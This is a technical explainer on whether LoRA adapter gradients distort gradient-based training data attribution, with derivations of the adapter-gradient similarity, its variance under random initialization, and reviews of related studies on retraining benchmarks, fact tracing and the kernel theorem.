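# Do low-rank adapters distort what gradients reveal about training data?

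## What do gradient-based analyses measure, and what would count as distortion?

Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. For large language models, most practical methods use gradients. For each training example, an analyst computes the direction in which the model's weights would move to fit that example better, then compares these directions. A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, often billions, so researchers commonly attach a low-rank adapter, a pair of thin matrices from a fine-tuning technique called LoRA, and compute the much smaller gradient for the adapter alone. Whether a conclusion still holds with adapter gradients depends on what the analyst wants the gradients to measure.

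### From one training step to a similarity score

A language model learns by lowering its loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the target text. The loss on one example z is ℓ(z; θ), where θ is the model's weights. The per-example gradient, ∇ℓ(z; θ), gives the rate at which this loss changes as each weight increases. For a weight matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns, the gradient is a matrix of the same shape, called the full gradient G. Each token in the example adds one term to G, the outer product of two vectors at that token's position: the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and the layer's input.

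In its simplest form, training takes one example at a time and steps against its gradient, with a small step size η:

θ_new = θ − η ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, worked out what such a step does to the loss on some other example z′. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

ℓ(z′; θ_new) ≈ ℓ(z′; θ) + ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · (θ_new − θ) = ℓ(z′; θ) − η ∇ℓ(z′; θ) · ∇ℓ(z; θ)

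So the loss on z′ falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. For example, in a model with two weights and η = 0.01, gradients of (3, 1) and (2, −1) have a dot product of 5, so training on the first example lowers the loss on the second by about 0.05. If the second gradient is (−1, 2) instead, the dot product is −1 and the loss rises by about 0.01. Garima and colleagues call training examples that lower the loss proponents and those that raise it opponents. Their method, TracIn, adds up these dot products over the course of training, in practice at a few saved checkpoints. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, they compared the estimate with the actual loss change at each step and found a correlation of 0.978. This is good support for the approximation within a single step, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone left an example out and retrained the model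 from the start.

This kind of comparison is called gradient similarity, and it can be computed as a dot product or as a cosine, which divides out the length of each gradient. In *LESS*, a method for choosing fine-tuning data, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that the dot product heavily favoured short training sequences, because averaging over few tokens leaves a larger gradient. They switched to the cosine, which measures how well two directions agree but no longer estimates the size of a loss change. They also replaced the training example's raw gradient with the update that Adam would make from it. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each weight's step by its recent gradient history, so the derivation above does not apply unchanged.

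### What the curvature term adds

An influence function starts from a different counterfactual. Suppose training has found the weights θ* that minimize the average loss, and someone now adds a copy of example z with a small weight ε. Where does the minimum move? At the new minimum two forces balance: the pull of the added example, ε∇ℓ(z; θ*), and the resistance of the rest of the data, which to first order is the Hessian H (the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss) times the displacement. The displacement is therefore −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*). Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the resulting effect on any measurable quantity f, such as the loss on a query:

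influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ*)

Without H⁻¹, this is the gradient dot product, apart from the sign. The inverse Hessian reduces the weight of directions that the rest of the training data constrain tightly and increases the weight of directions they constrain loosely. If the loss has curvature 100 along one direction and 1 along another, equal gradient components move the weights 100 times less along the first. A feature that every document shares, such as formatting, can dominate the plain dot product but contribute little after this correction.

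The formula assumes that there is a unique minimum and that training has reached it. Neural networks seldom satisfy either condition, and their H may not be invertible. Grosse and colleagues therefore use an approximate curvature matrix with a small constant added in every direction, and they reinterpret the score. It then estimates how the weights would respond to the example if both the weights and the network's outputs had to stay close to where training left them. This is a local quantity, and earlier work they cite had already found that influence functions match actual retraining poorly.

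The plain dot product and the curvature-corrected version are both computed from per-example gradients. If an adapter changes the angles between those gradients, it affects both scores, though not necessarily to the same degree.

### Attribution, selection and clustering

In attribution, the analyst scores each training example by its importance to a chosen output. In data selection, the analyst starts with a few examples of a wanted skill and searches a large pool for training data whose gradients point the same way. Xia and colleagues searched a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples this way, and models trained on the best-scoring 5% often did better than models trained on all of it. In clustering, the analyst needs no target and groups examples whose gradients would push the model in similar directions, in the hope that the groups correspond to skills, topics or behaviours.

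Safety is one reason to analyze gradients. Fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests even when no document looks harmful, so a filter that reads the documents has little to catch. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used gradients to look for the responsible documents. They began with a known case, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 closely matched secure code samples by how similar their gradients were to those of the model's own harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure sample outscored a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but a weak 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, where chance is 50%.

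They then turned to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. They grouped the gradients of 43,469 unsafe responses into clusters, scored every Tulu example against the cluster centres, removed the top-scoring 20% and trained on the rest. For a small Qwen model, the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack fell from 47.7% to 37%. When the same share of data was instead chosen for removal by a language model that read each document, the rate was 47.3%. The result shows that the examples removed by gradient score contributed to the weakness as a group, but it doesn't show that each one did.

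Reddy and colleagues took gradients of the full weight matrices in the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and compressed them. Their work is evidence that gradients carry a signal about safety. Because they did not use adapters, it does not show whether adapter gradients would have picked out the same fifth of the data.

### LoRA and the size of its gradients

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced low-rank adaptation to make fine-tuning cheaper. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every entry of a weight matrix. LoRA freezes the original matrix W0 and trains an addition to it:

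W = W0 + sBA

The matrix A has r rows and d_in columns and is applied to the layer's input. B has d_out rows and r columns and maps the result to the layer's output space. The rank r is small, often between 4 and 64, and it limits the number of independent directions in which the addition can change the layer. The scale s is a fixed multiplier, usually a constant alpha divided by r. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first update. A starts at random. Hu and colleagues drew its entries from a Gaussian, while *Rethinking Adapter Placement* (2026) describes the standard choice as a uniform distribution scaled to the layer's size by the Kaiming rule. The initialization draw is the particular set of values sampled for A.

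For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used low-rank adapters to cut training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With rank 4 and adapters on only two of the attention matrices in each layer, the file that stores a fine-tuned version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

A gradient has one entry per trainable parameter, so the same arithmetic applies. A 4096 by 4096 weight matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 8, A and B have 32,768 entries each, for a total of 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. At two bytes per entry, one example's full gradient for this layer takes about 34 megabytes, and its adapter gradient takes about 131 kilobytes. For a million examples, that is 34 terabytes compared with 131 gigabytes, and a language model has hundreds of such matrices. Adapters mainly reduce storage and the computation needed for later comparisons, because computing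 an adapter gradient still requires a backward pass through the network.

Even adapter gradients are often too large to store, so researchers shorten them with a random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random matrix and roughly preserves dot products. Xia and colleagues used an adapter whose gradient was less than 2% of the size of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model, then projected it down to 8,192 numbers per example and checkpoint.

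An adapter gradient differs from a projection of this general kind because what it retains depends on the values of the adapter's matrices, A and B. By the chain rule, it is the full gradient multiplied by one of these matrices.

### When LoRA trained the model, and when it is only a probe

Adapter gradients turn up in two situations that call for different standards.

Sometimes the model under study was itself trained with LoRA. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a four-billion-parameter Qwen model through rank-64 adapters on all its linear layers, then searched for the documents behind each fact using gradients of the 129.9 million adapter parameters. Because W0 stays fixed in such training, the one-step derivation holds with A and B in place of θ, and it uses the adapter gradient. The full gradient would include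 directions in which training could not have moved the model, so a disagreement between full-gradient and adapter-gradient scores does not show that the adapter distorts attribution.

Other work uses LoRA as a low-compute probe for a model whose full weights have been or will be trained. Xia and colleagues' procedure can be used this way. They briefly train an adapter on a random 5% of the pool, score all candidates with its gradients, and train a target model on the selected data, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. The target may be a different, larger model. *Influcoder* (2026) moves further from the full weights by training a text encoder to reproduce gradient-based rankings. Its ground-truth rankings come from cosine similarities between adapter gradients, so training would pass any errors in those rankings on to the encoder.

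When an adapter is used as a probe, its gradient substitutes for the gradient of other parameters, so it is reasonable to ask how good a substitute it is. This is true even when the final model also uses LoRA, because a new training run normally has its own adapter, whose matrices may not resemble the probe's.

A gradient-based analysis may produce a ranking, a selected subset or a set of clusters. The analysis is distorted if that result changes because the gradients are taken with respect to the particular adapter matrices A and B instead of the parameters whose training we are studying. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant changes none of these results, so it isn't distortion.

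### Four yardsticks

**Agreement with full-gradient scores.** The most direct test scores the same examples with adapter gradients and with full gradients, then correlates the scores or counts how many examples rank near the top of both lists. It requires no retraining and separates the adapter's effect from other sources of error. But full-gradient scores are themselves estimates, so adapter scores could match them closely and share their errors. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, found that earlier influence-function and gradient-agreement methods were poor predictors of retraining results on standard vision and language tasks.

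**Prediction of retraining results.** Park and colleagues proposed judging attribution scores by how well they predict the outputs of retrained models. They draw random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and train a model on each, which they say takes 100 to 500 models. For a given query, the prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' attribution scores. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between these predictions and the retrained models' actual outputs, averaged over queries. For adapters, the retraining method also matters, because retraining with LoRA tests the scores for a LoRA-trained model, while testing the probe requires retraining the full weights.

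LDS has become the standard measure, but its absolute values need careful interpretation because random variation between training runs pulls them towards zero. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows that the ordinary (Pearson) version of the score shrinks by a factor of √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the ratio of this noise to the variance caused by the choice of subset, and R is the number of training runs per subset. For a small image classifier, they estimated a median λ of 3.43, so with the usual five runs a perfect attribution method would score about 0.77. For a BERT text classifier, with λ at 0.19, it would score 0.98. The shrinkage is the same for any two methods tested on the same retrained models, so it doesn't make a comparison between adapter and full gradients unfair. The comparison does become unfair if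 one side averages its scores over several trained models and the other uses one, because averaging also removes noise from the attribution method and raises its LDS.

The score is also limited because, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, it tests only how well sums of individual scores rank the outcomes. A method can therefore do well while getting the size of every effect wrong, and sums of individual scores cannot represent two documents that matter only in combination.

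**Recovery of known sources or groups.** An experimenter can build a dataset in which the right answer is known and check whether the method finds it. Garima and colleagues gave 10% of an image dataset wrong labels and ranked every example by its influence on its own loss; more than 80% of the mislabelled images were in the first fifth of the list. Yu and colleagues added documents containing made-up facts, so the model could have learned those facts only from them, and measured the share of these documents that a method ranked at the top. For clustering, the equivalent is to mix examples from known tasks and check whether the clusters match the tasks. These tests are easy to run and interpret, but the known source of a piece of information is not always what influenced the model.

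If the purpose is to choose data, one can measure **performance after training on the selected data**. Xia and colleagues did this with benchmark accuracy, and Reddy and colleagues with attack success. This is the closest of the four to practical use but also the least precise, because two quite different subsets may train equally good models, so a badly distorted ranking can still produce a good outcome. Park and colleagues raise a related objection to all such auxiliary tasks, which is that the results may depend too much on the details of the task to support comparisons across settings.

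### Why the yardsticks can disagree

The four tests measure different things, so a method can do well on one and badly on another even when nothing is wrong with the gradients. In the simplest case, fifty documents state the same fact. To do well on a recovery test, a method must rank all fifty at the top of the list. Retraining on random halves of the data will show almost no effect to predict, because nearly every half will contain about twenty-five of the documents and the model will learn the fact nearly every time. Full-gradient similarity may be high for all fifty, or small for all fifty if the model already knows the fact and its loss is close to zero.

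Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, observed such a split. For factual questions to an eight-billion-parameter model, they retrieved sentences from a pool of 19.6 million, using either their own gradient method or BM25, a classical search formula that matches words. BM25 was better at finding sentences that state the fact, while the gradient method was better at finding sentences that raised the probability of the correct answer when the model was trained on them for one more step. Many of these reinforced a name or a type of relation without containing the fact. Which method is better therefore depends on whether the user wants sentences that state the fact or sentences that influence the model's answer. TRAK, the gradient method of Park and colleagues, did much worse with a larger pool. Its mean reciprocal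 rank (1 if the first correct sentence always comes first) fell from 0.401 with 300 distractors per query to 0.001 against the full pool.

Word matching beats gradients on some benchmarks of this kind and loses to them on others. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks differing in corpus, query design and task all at once. Their own experiments suggest that a bad result may not be the adapter's fault. In one setting, where half the documents were decoys in the format of the queries, the plain gradient dot product recovered 1% of the planted documents. Recovery rose to 100%, with the same model and adapter, when they switched to a loss whose gradient does not fade as the model's confidence increases and scored each document by its ten strongest tokens instead of all of them. On a second benchmark, which retrains the model without the top-ranked documents, the change of loss still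 helped, but restricting the score to ten tokens moved the result by at most six percentage points in either direction.

A poor result from adapter gradients is evidence of distortion only if full gradients do better with the same loss, checkpoint and treatment of tokens. Yu and colleagues trained three models for each dataset, changing only the order of the data and keeping the same initialization draw. The spread between these models therefore doesn't measure how much the scores depend on the random initial values in the adapter matrix A.

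## What part of the full gradient does an adapter gradient keep?

An adapter gradient is the full gradient G multiplied by A or B, so it starts out as a random projection of G. Averaged over random draws of A, dot products between adapter gradients match those between full gradients, apart from a constant factor in each layer, but for any one draw they can differ greatly.

### The chain rule, applied to B and then to A

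Suppose we change B by a small matrix dB and leave A alone. The weight matrix W = W0 + sBA then changes by s dB A. To first order, the loss changes by the dot product of G with this change, where the dot product of two matrices is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Moving A to the other side turns this into the dot product of sGAᵀ with dB, so sGAᵀ is the gradient for B. (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged.) If we change A by dA instead, W changes by sB dA, and the same step gives sBᵀG:

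gradient for B = s G Aᵀ, with d_out rows and r columns

gradient for A = s Bᵀ G, with r rows and d_in columns

For a single token, the full gradient is δxᵀ, where x is the layer's input and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for B is sδ(Ax)ᵀ, which contains all of δ but depends on the input only through Ax, a list of r numbers. The gradient for A is s(Bᵀδ)xᵀ, which contains the whole input but only r numbers computed from δ. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and an adapter of rank 8, each gradient keeps one of these vectors whole and reduces the other from 4,096 numbers to 8.

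### A dot product with an altered ruler

The adapter gradient of an example consists of both matrices together, so the dot product for examples i and j has two terms:

s² [ trace(G_i AᵀA G_jᵀ) + trace(G_iᵀ BBᵀ G_j) ]

The full-gradient dot product is trace(G_i G_jᵀ), which equals trace(G_iᵀ G_j), where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each term of the adapter-gradient dot product is one of these expressions with an extra matrix in the middle, AᵀA on the input side or BBᵀ on the output side.

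The extra matrix, AᵀA, weights agreement between two examples differently depending on its direction in the input space. The ordinary inner product gives every unit direction u a weight of 1, but AᵀA gives it a weight of ‖Au‖². If that weight is 1.5, agreement along u counts one and a half times as much as it should. A has only r rows, so there are d_in − r independent directions in which the weight is zero and agreement doesn't count.

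Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization*, describe the same effect as a change to the weights. A small gradient step on A and B moves W against the direction

Φ(G) = s² (BBᵀG + GAᵀA)

instead of G. The adapter dot product is the ordinary dot product of G_i with Φ(G_j), so it estimates how much an adapter step on example j lowers the loss on example i. Ouyang and colleagues point out that Φ is generally not an orthogonal projector, which would delete part of G and leave the rest as it was. Φ also stretches or shrinks what remains. To find the deleted part, they take U, a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the columns of B, and V, a similar set spanning the rows of A. The part of G that the adapter loses is then

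(I − UUᵀ) G (I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. A gradient that lies entirely in this part gives an adapter gradient of zero.

The part of the gradient that adapters lose is useful for learning. Ouyang and colleagues trained rank-8 adapters in the usual way while also updating the original weights with that lost part. The language model RoBERTa-Base then averaged 85.26 on six language-understanding tasks, compared with 83.44 for ordinary LoRA and about the same as the 85.20 for full fine-tuning. An adapter probe therefore discards directions that full fine-tuning uses.

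### Two inputs, one output and a rank-1 adapter

B starts at zero, so at first the gradient for A is zero and only the AᵀA term contributes. The other term appears as B grows. An example with just two weights is enough to show the effect a random A can have.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. One training example has the input (1, 0), another has (0, 1), and the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 1 for both. Their full gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine similarity is 0. A gradient step on the first example changes only the first weight, which doesn't affect the layer's output for the second example.

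If we now attach a rank-1 adapter with A = (a1, a2) and B = 0, the gradient for B is a single number, s·a1 for the first example and s·a2 for the second. The cosine between the two adapter gradients is +1 if a1 and a2 have the same sign and −1 if they have opposite signs, so the gradients point in either the same direction or opposite directions. Each outcome occurs in half of all random draws of A.

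For a model trained through this adapter, the result is correct. A step of size η on the first example sets B to −ηs·a1, which changes the output for the second example by −ηs²·a1·a2, so the two examples help or hinder each other. But if the adapter is a probe for full fine-tuning, the correct cosine is 0, and both possible results, 1 and −1, are as far from 0 as a cosine can be.

### Correct on average, up to a factor

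The dot product in this example is s²·a1·a2. It is positive in half of the draws and negative in the other half, and it averages 0, which matches the dot product of the full gradients. In larger layers, the average also matches, up to a constant factor. Each entry of AᵀA is the dot product of two columns of A. If the entries of A are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², the diagonal entries of AᵀA average rσ² and the off-diagonal entries average zero. The average of AᵀA is therefore rσ² times the identity matrix, and at B = 0 the adapter dot product averages s²rσ² times the full-gradient dot product. This factor is the same for all pairs of examples, so it doesn't change rankings within one layer.

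The factor rσ² can change the balance between layers. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* shows that with the default uniform initialization, it equals r/(3·d_in), where d_in is the width of the layer's input. A layer with three times as many inputs therefore gets a third of the weight when an analyst adds up dot products over the whole model. In a typical language model, this reduces the contribution of the last matrix in each feed-forward block, because its input is several times wider than that of the other matrices. Dividing each layer's dot product by its own factor restores the balance on average.

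Cosines, however, are biased, because a cosine also divides by two lengths that depend on A. Suppose two single-token examples have the same δ and inputs with a cosine of 0.5. A rank-1 adapter with Gaussian A can only give a gradient cosine of +1 or −1, and over many draws of A these average to 1/3 instead of 1/2. At higher ranks this bias becomes small, and variation between draws is the larger problem.

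### How far off a single draw can be

To calculate this variation, let the entries of A be Gaussian with variance 1/r, so that the average of AᵀA is exactly the identity, and leave out the constant s². Write S for G_iᵀG_j. The adapter dot product at B = 0 is then the sum of aᵀSa over the r rows a of A. The rows are independent, and the standard formula for the variance of such a Gaussian expression gives

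variance = (‖S‖² + trace(S²)) / r

where ‖S‖² is the sum of the squared entries of S.

If two single-token gradients have length 1 and perpendicular inputs, their full-gradient dot product and trace(S²) are both 0. ‖S‖² is the squared cosine between their output derivatives, which is at most 1. The standard deviation is therefore at most 1/√r, or 0.35 at rank 8 and 0.125 at rank 64. At rank 8, two examples whose full gradients in this layer have a dot product of 0 can easily score 0.3 or −0.3, on a scale where identical examples average 1.

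This error is large for the amount of storage used. In a layer with 4,096 outputs, the gradient for B at rank 8 has 32,768 entries. An unstructured random projection of the same size, which mixes all the entries of G, would have a standard deviation of only 0.0055. The adapter does worse because it multiplies every row of G by the same small matrix. In a single-token gradient, all the rows are multiples of the same input, so they have the same relative error, and adding them up doesn't reduce it.

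The distortion is smaller for longer examples if their tokens have varied inputs. When i and j are the same example, the formula gives the variation in the squared length of its gradient. For a gradient of length 1 along a single input direction, the standard deviation at rank 8 is 0.5. It falls to 0.125 if the gradient is spread evenly over 16 perpendicular directions. The distortion is largest for short texts and for texts whose loss comes mainly from one surprising token.

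Adapting more matrices also reduces the error, since each has its own A. Suppose a model has four adapted matrices in each of 34 blocks, or 136 in total, all with rank 8. If the matrices carry equal weight and their A's are drawn independently, the standard deviation for the whole model is 0.35 divided by √136, or about 0.03. An error of that size would matter little when comparing a cosine of 0.4 with one of 0.1, but it could still reorder examples with similar scores.

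In real models, some matrices contribute more to the gradient than others. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* estimated the expected squared length of the initial adapter gradient for each of the 252 matrices in Qwen3-8B. One matrix, in the feed-forward part of the seventh block (numbered 6), accounted for 14.7 to 18.2% of the total. If all 252 matrices had equal shares, the standard deviation at rank 8 would be 0.022. If one matrix has 14.7 to 18.2% and the others split the rest equally, the standard deviation is between 0.055 and 0.067, the same as for 28 to 41 matrices with equal shares. The other shares are also uneven, which would raise it further.

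### LoRA as gradient compression

Researchers who study why LoRA trains well have arrived at the same matrix AᵀA. Hao, Cao and Mou (2024), in *FLORA*, started from the observation that A changes little when the learning rate is small, so that almost all of the change in the weights comes from B. If A keeps its initial value A0, the total change after many steps is approximately

−η (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_T) A0ᵀA0

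where G_t is here the full gradient at step t, and the scale s is 1. On this account LoRA compresses each gradient by multiplying it by A0ᵀ, then decompresses it by multiplying by A0. For a small image classifier, they found that training B alone performed about as well as ordinary LoRA and matched an explicit random projection.

The decompressed gradient is a very noisy copy of the original. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) splits it into the true gradient plus a noise term, G(AᵀA − I), and finds that with Kaiming-uniform initialization the noise nearly cancels the gradient. The cancellation reflects the factor r/(3·d_in), less than 0.001 for a rank-8 adapter on 4,096 inputs. This factor slows training, but it affects similarity scores less than the near-cancellation suggests, because it shrinks all dot products in the layer alike.

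In *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA*, Malekmohammadi, Smith and colleagues (2026) calculated that, after correcting for scale, the ratio of signal to noise for one row of G is r/(d_in + 1) in squared length. At rank 8 with 4,096 inputs, the squared length of the noise is about 512 times that of the signal. Dot products can still be usable, even when the decompressed gradient looks nothing like the original, because the noise is spread over 4,096 directions and a dot product with another example's gradient picks up only the part that lies along that gradient. For a perpendicular gradient, this is 512/4,096, or 1/8, which is the variance of 1/r found above.

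*LoRA-GA²* (He and Fan, 2026) argues that a random A0 leaves the quality of the compression to chance, because it depends on whether A0ᵀA0 happens to preserve the main directions of the gradients. The method collects full gradients over a few trial steps, restores the original weights, and starts the adapter along the directions in which those gradients are largest. This makes sense for training but is a less obvious choice for a probe. An A chosen this way keeps more of what most examples share, and dot products between the compressed gradients no longer average to those between the full gradients. Rare examples whose gradients lie in other directions could disappear from the comparison.

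Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Pro*, showed that optimizing with LoRA is equivalent to full fine-tuning with a low-rank gradient built from the gradients of A and B. *AltLoRA* (2025) shows that LoRA matches ordinary full fine-tuning to first order only when this combined gradient is close to G. Torroba-Hennigen, Lang and colleagues, in *On the Duality between Gradient Transformations and Adapters*, proved that training adapters is equivalent to running the optimizer on a transformed, smaller gradient. These results describe what LoRA does to a gradient, but they don't show that the low-rank gradient is a good substitute for G. *LoRA-Pro* and *AltLoRA* both propose changes to LoRA because it often isn't.

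Compression also does not hide individual examples. Hu, Düngler and colleagues (2026) proved in *LoRA and Privacy* that multiplying two different gradient matrices by the same random AᵀA leaves them different with probability 1. They then tested whether an attacker could detect if a chosen image had been used to train a classifier with LoRA. The attacker knew all the other training images and could choose the one to look for. At every rank from 16 to 512, the attack gave a randomly chosen model trained with the image a higher score than one trained without it at least 99.6% of the time. An adapter gradient can therefore be enough to tell two examples apart even when it distorts how similar they are.

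### All examples share the same error

Even if a similarity score is right on average, that is little reassurance within a run, where the errors do not average out because every example is compared using the same A.

Suppose documents on one topic share an input direction u. With Gaussian A, ‖Au‖² averages 1 over draws, with a standard deviation of √(2/r), or 0.5 at rank 8. If the draw gives 1.5, that layer overweights the topic in every comparison in the run. Sampling more documents does not reduce the error, and repeating the analysis with the same adapter reproduces it exactly. Only new draws of A or a higher rank would reduce it.

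The dominant matrix in Qwen3-8B may be especially sensitive to this. *Rethinking Adapter Placement* traces its large gradients partly to an input concentrated in particular channels (entries of x). If one channel dominated completely, the squared length of one column of A would set the weight of the whole matrix for every pair of examples. Under the default uniform initialization at rank 8, the standard deviation of this squared length is about 32% of its mean.

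Shared errors can create structure, as a larger version of the two-weight example shows. Suppose the layer has 1,000 inputs and one output, and each of 1,000 examples uses a different input and has an output derivative of 1. The full gradients are all perpendicular to one another, so there are no groups to find. With a rank-1 adapter at B = 0, every pair of gradients has a cosine of +1 or −1, and the examples split cleanly into two groups according to the sign of the entry of A for each example's input. A new random draw of A would give two different groups, separated just as cleanly.

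Hao and colleagues have experimental evidence that keeping the random matrix fixed causes much of the performance loss in training. In their image classifier, using one random matrix throughout gave clearly worse results than full training, but drawing a new matrix of the same rank at each step largely restored performance. Their FLORA method uses this idea, and they tested it on German-to-English translation with a small GPT-2 model. At rank 256, it scored 25.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 13.4 for LoRA and 24.9 for training without compression. This comparison isolates the effect of redrawing the matrix less well than the first, because FLORA also updates the full weights directly. In both experiments, drawing new matrices lets errors from different steps cancel, but an analyst who scores a whole dataset with one adapter doesn't get this benefit.

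### The kernel theorem and the rank it needs

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known argument that adapter gradients preserve similarity. It studies the kernel, a table of dot products between the gradients of every pair of examples, using gradients of the model's output instead of its loss. For a model with a single output, each example's loss gradient is its output gradient multiplied by a number, so both kinds of gradient give the same cosine similarities between examples, apart from sign.

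Their theorem covers a fully connected layer with one input vector per example. They assume that training shows kernel behaviour, which means that each step changes the output almost linearly and that the gradients stay close to their values before training. They also take A to be Gaussian and B to be zero throughout. Writing δ now for the derivative of the output, the full kernel entry for two examples is (δ_i · δ_j)(x_i · x_j), and the LoRA entry is (δ_i · δ_j)(Ax_i · Ax_j). The only difference is the random projection of the inputs. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on random projections, limits the chance of a large error for one pair, and adding up these chances covers all the pairs. If the squared lengths of all the δ and x are at most c, then for N examples the probability that any entry is off by c²ε or more is at most

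4N² exp(−(ε² − ε³) r/4)

The required rank grows only logarithmically with the number of examples, but the constants are large. With c = 1 and 1,000 examples, the formula requires a rank of about 8,100 to keep all errors below 0.1 with 95% probability. That is more than the full width of a 4,096-input layer. At rank 8 or 64, the bound exceeds 1 for any dataset of two or more examples, whatever error we accept, so the theorem guarantees nothing and can't by itself justify a rank-8 probe. Adapter gradients may still work at those ranks, because the theorem's guarantee is for the worst pair in a single layer. The variance calculation is a better guide to the typical pair.

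The theorem's other assumptions also limit where it applies. To prove that LoRA training has kernel behaviour, Malladi and colleagues let the rank grow in proportion to the network's width, but in practice people keep the rank small. They consider the theorem meaningful only for fine-tuning with plain gradient descent on tasks phrased as natural text prompts. Even in that setting, only 8 of 14 tasks consistently showed kernel behaviour in tests on RoBERTa-base with few training examples.

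On six of these tasks, classifiers built from the full kernel and from the LoRA kernel performed about equally well. With 64 examples per class, both reached 89.2% accuracy on movie-review sentiment. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the full kernel reached 66.5% and the LoRA kernel 63.5%, a gap smaller than the variation between training samples. Similar accuracy doesn't establish that the similarities match for individual pairs of examples, since two quite different tables of similarities can produce equally good classifiers.

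The algebra behind the theorem extends beyond a single layer. For a model approximated as linear in its weights, *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) writes the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the adapter as the derivatives with respect to the full weights, multiplied by a matrix built from the initial A and B. The dot product of two adapter gradients is therefore the dot product of the corresponding full gradients, weighted by this matrix times its transpose. This holds for any number of outputs and tokens, and B does not have to be zero.

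### Weights without an adapter

So far, every weight matrix in the comparison has had an adapter. The full-gradient dot product is a sum over all the weights in the model, while the adapter version includes only the matrices that have adapters.

Leaving out layers causes a different kind of error from projection. Suppose the gradients of two examples have a dot product of +1 in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and −3 in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The full-gradient score is −2, so training on one example raises the loss on the other. An adapter on the attention layers alone gives +1 on average, after correction for scale. A higher rank or more draws would bring the estimate closer to +1, which has the wrong sign.

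Leaving some layers without adapters does no harm if the final model has adapters on the same layers, but when adapter gradients are used to study full fine-tuning, placement can matter more than rank. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared placements in training. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank-256 adapters on the attention layers did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward layers, although both had about the same number of trainable parameters. Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no further benefit. Thinking Machines offers a possible explanation based on the kernel theorem. The layers with the most parameters usually contribute most to gradient dot products, so the LoRA kernel can approximate the full one only if those layers have adapters. The study did not measure the kernels.

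*Rethinking Adapter Placement* reports that Llama-3.1-8B averaged 61.8 on six benchmarks after instruction tuning with one adapter, placed on the dominant feed-forward matrix, compared with 58.2 with adapters throughout the model. This doesn't show that omitting the other matrices is harmless when comparing gradients, because a model can learn a task well through one matrix even if the gradients there are a poor guide to similarity elsewhere. A probe using only that adapter would ignore any agreement or disagreement in the other matrices. It would also have only one draw of A, so the error for two unrelated single-token examples would return to as much as 0.35 at rank 8.

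## Why do A and B give different views of the same example?

An adapter gradient has two parts, one for each matrix. The gradient for B depends on A, which starts out random and hardly changes during training. The gradient for A depends on B, which starts at zero and is learned from the examples the model has already trained on. How similar two examples look therefore depends partly on when the analyst computes their gradients.

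### The first steps of training

At the start of training, B = 0, so the gradient for A, sBᵀG, is exactly zero for every example. Every score therefore comes from the gradient for B, sGAᵀ, which depends on each token's input x only through the r numbers in Ax. A has not yet been trained, so the data have no influence on how it reduces x to these numbers.

Suppose training now takes one step of gradient descent, with learning rate η, on a single token with input x₁ and output derivative δ₁. A does not move, because its gradient was zero. B becomes −ηs δ₁(A₀x₁)ᵀ, where A₀ is the initial A. For another single-token example i, the gradient for A is now

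−ηs² (δ₁ · δ_i) (A₀x₁) x_iᵀ

This contains the whole input x_i, but the output derivative δ_i enters only through its dot product with δ₁. If the two are perpendicular, the gradient for A is still zero. After more steps B is a sum of such terms, so the gradient for A covers at most r output directions, all of which come from earlier training. (With Adam this is only roughly true, because Adam rescales each entry of B's update separately.)

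The random matrix A₀ still plays a part, since B grew from gradients that had passed through it. After several steps, the dot product of two examples' gradients for A is a sum over pairs of past training tokens t and u:

η²s⁴ Σ (δ_t · δ_i)(δ_u · δ_j)(A₀x_t · A₀x_u)(x_i · x_j)

A₀ now distorts the comparison between past training inputs, while the inputs of the two examples being scored enter through their exact dot product.

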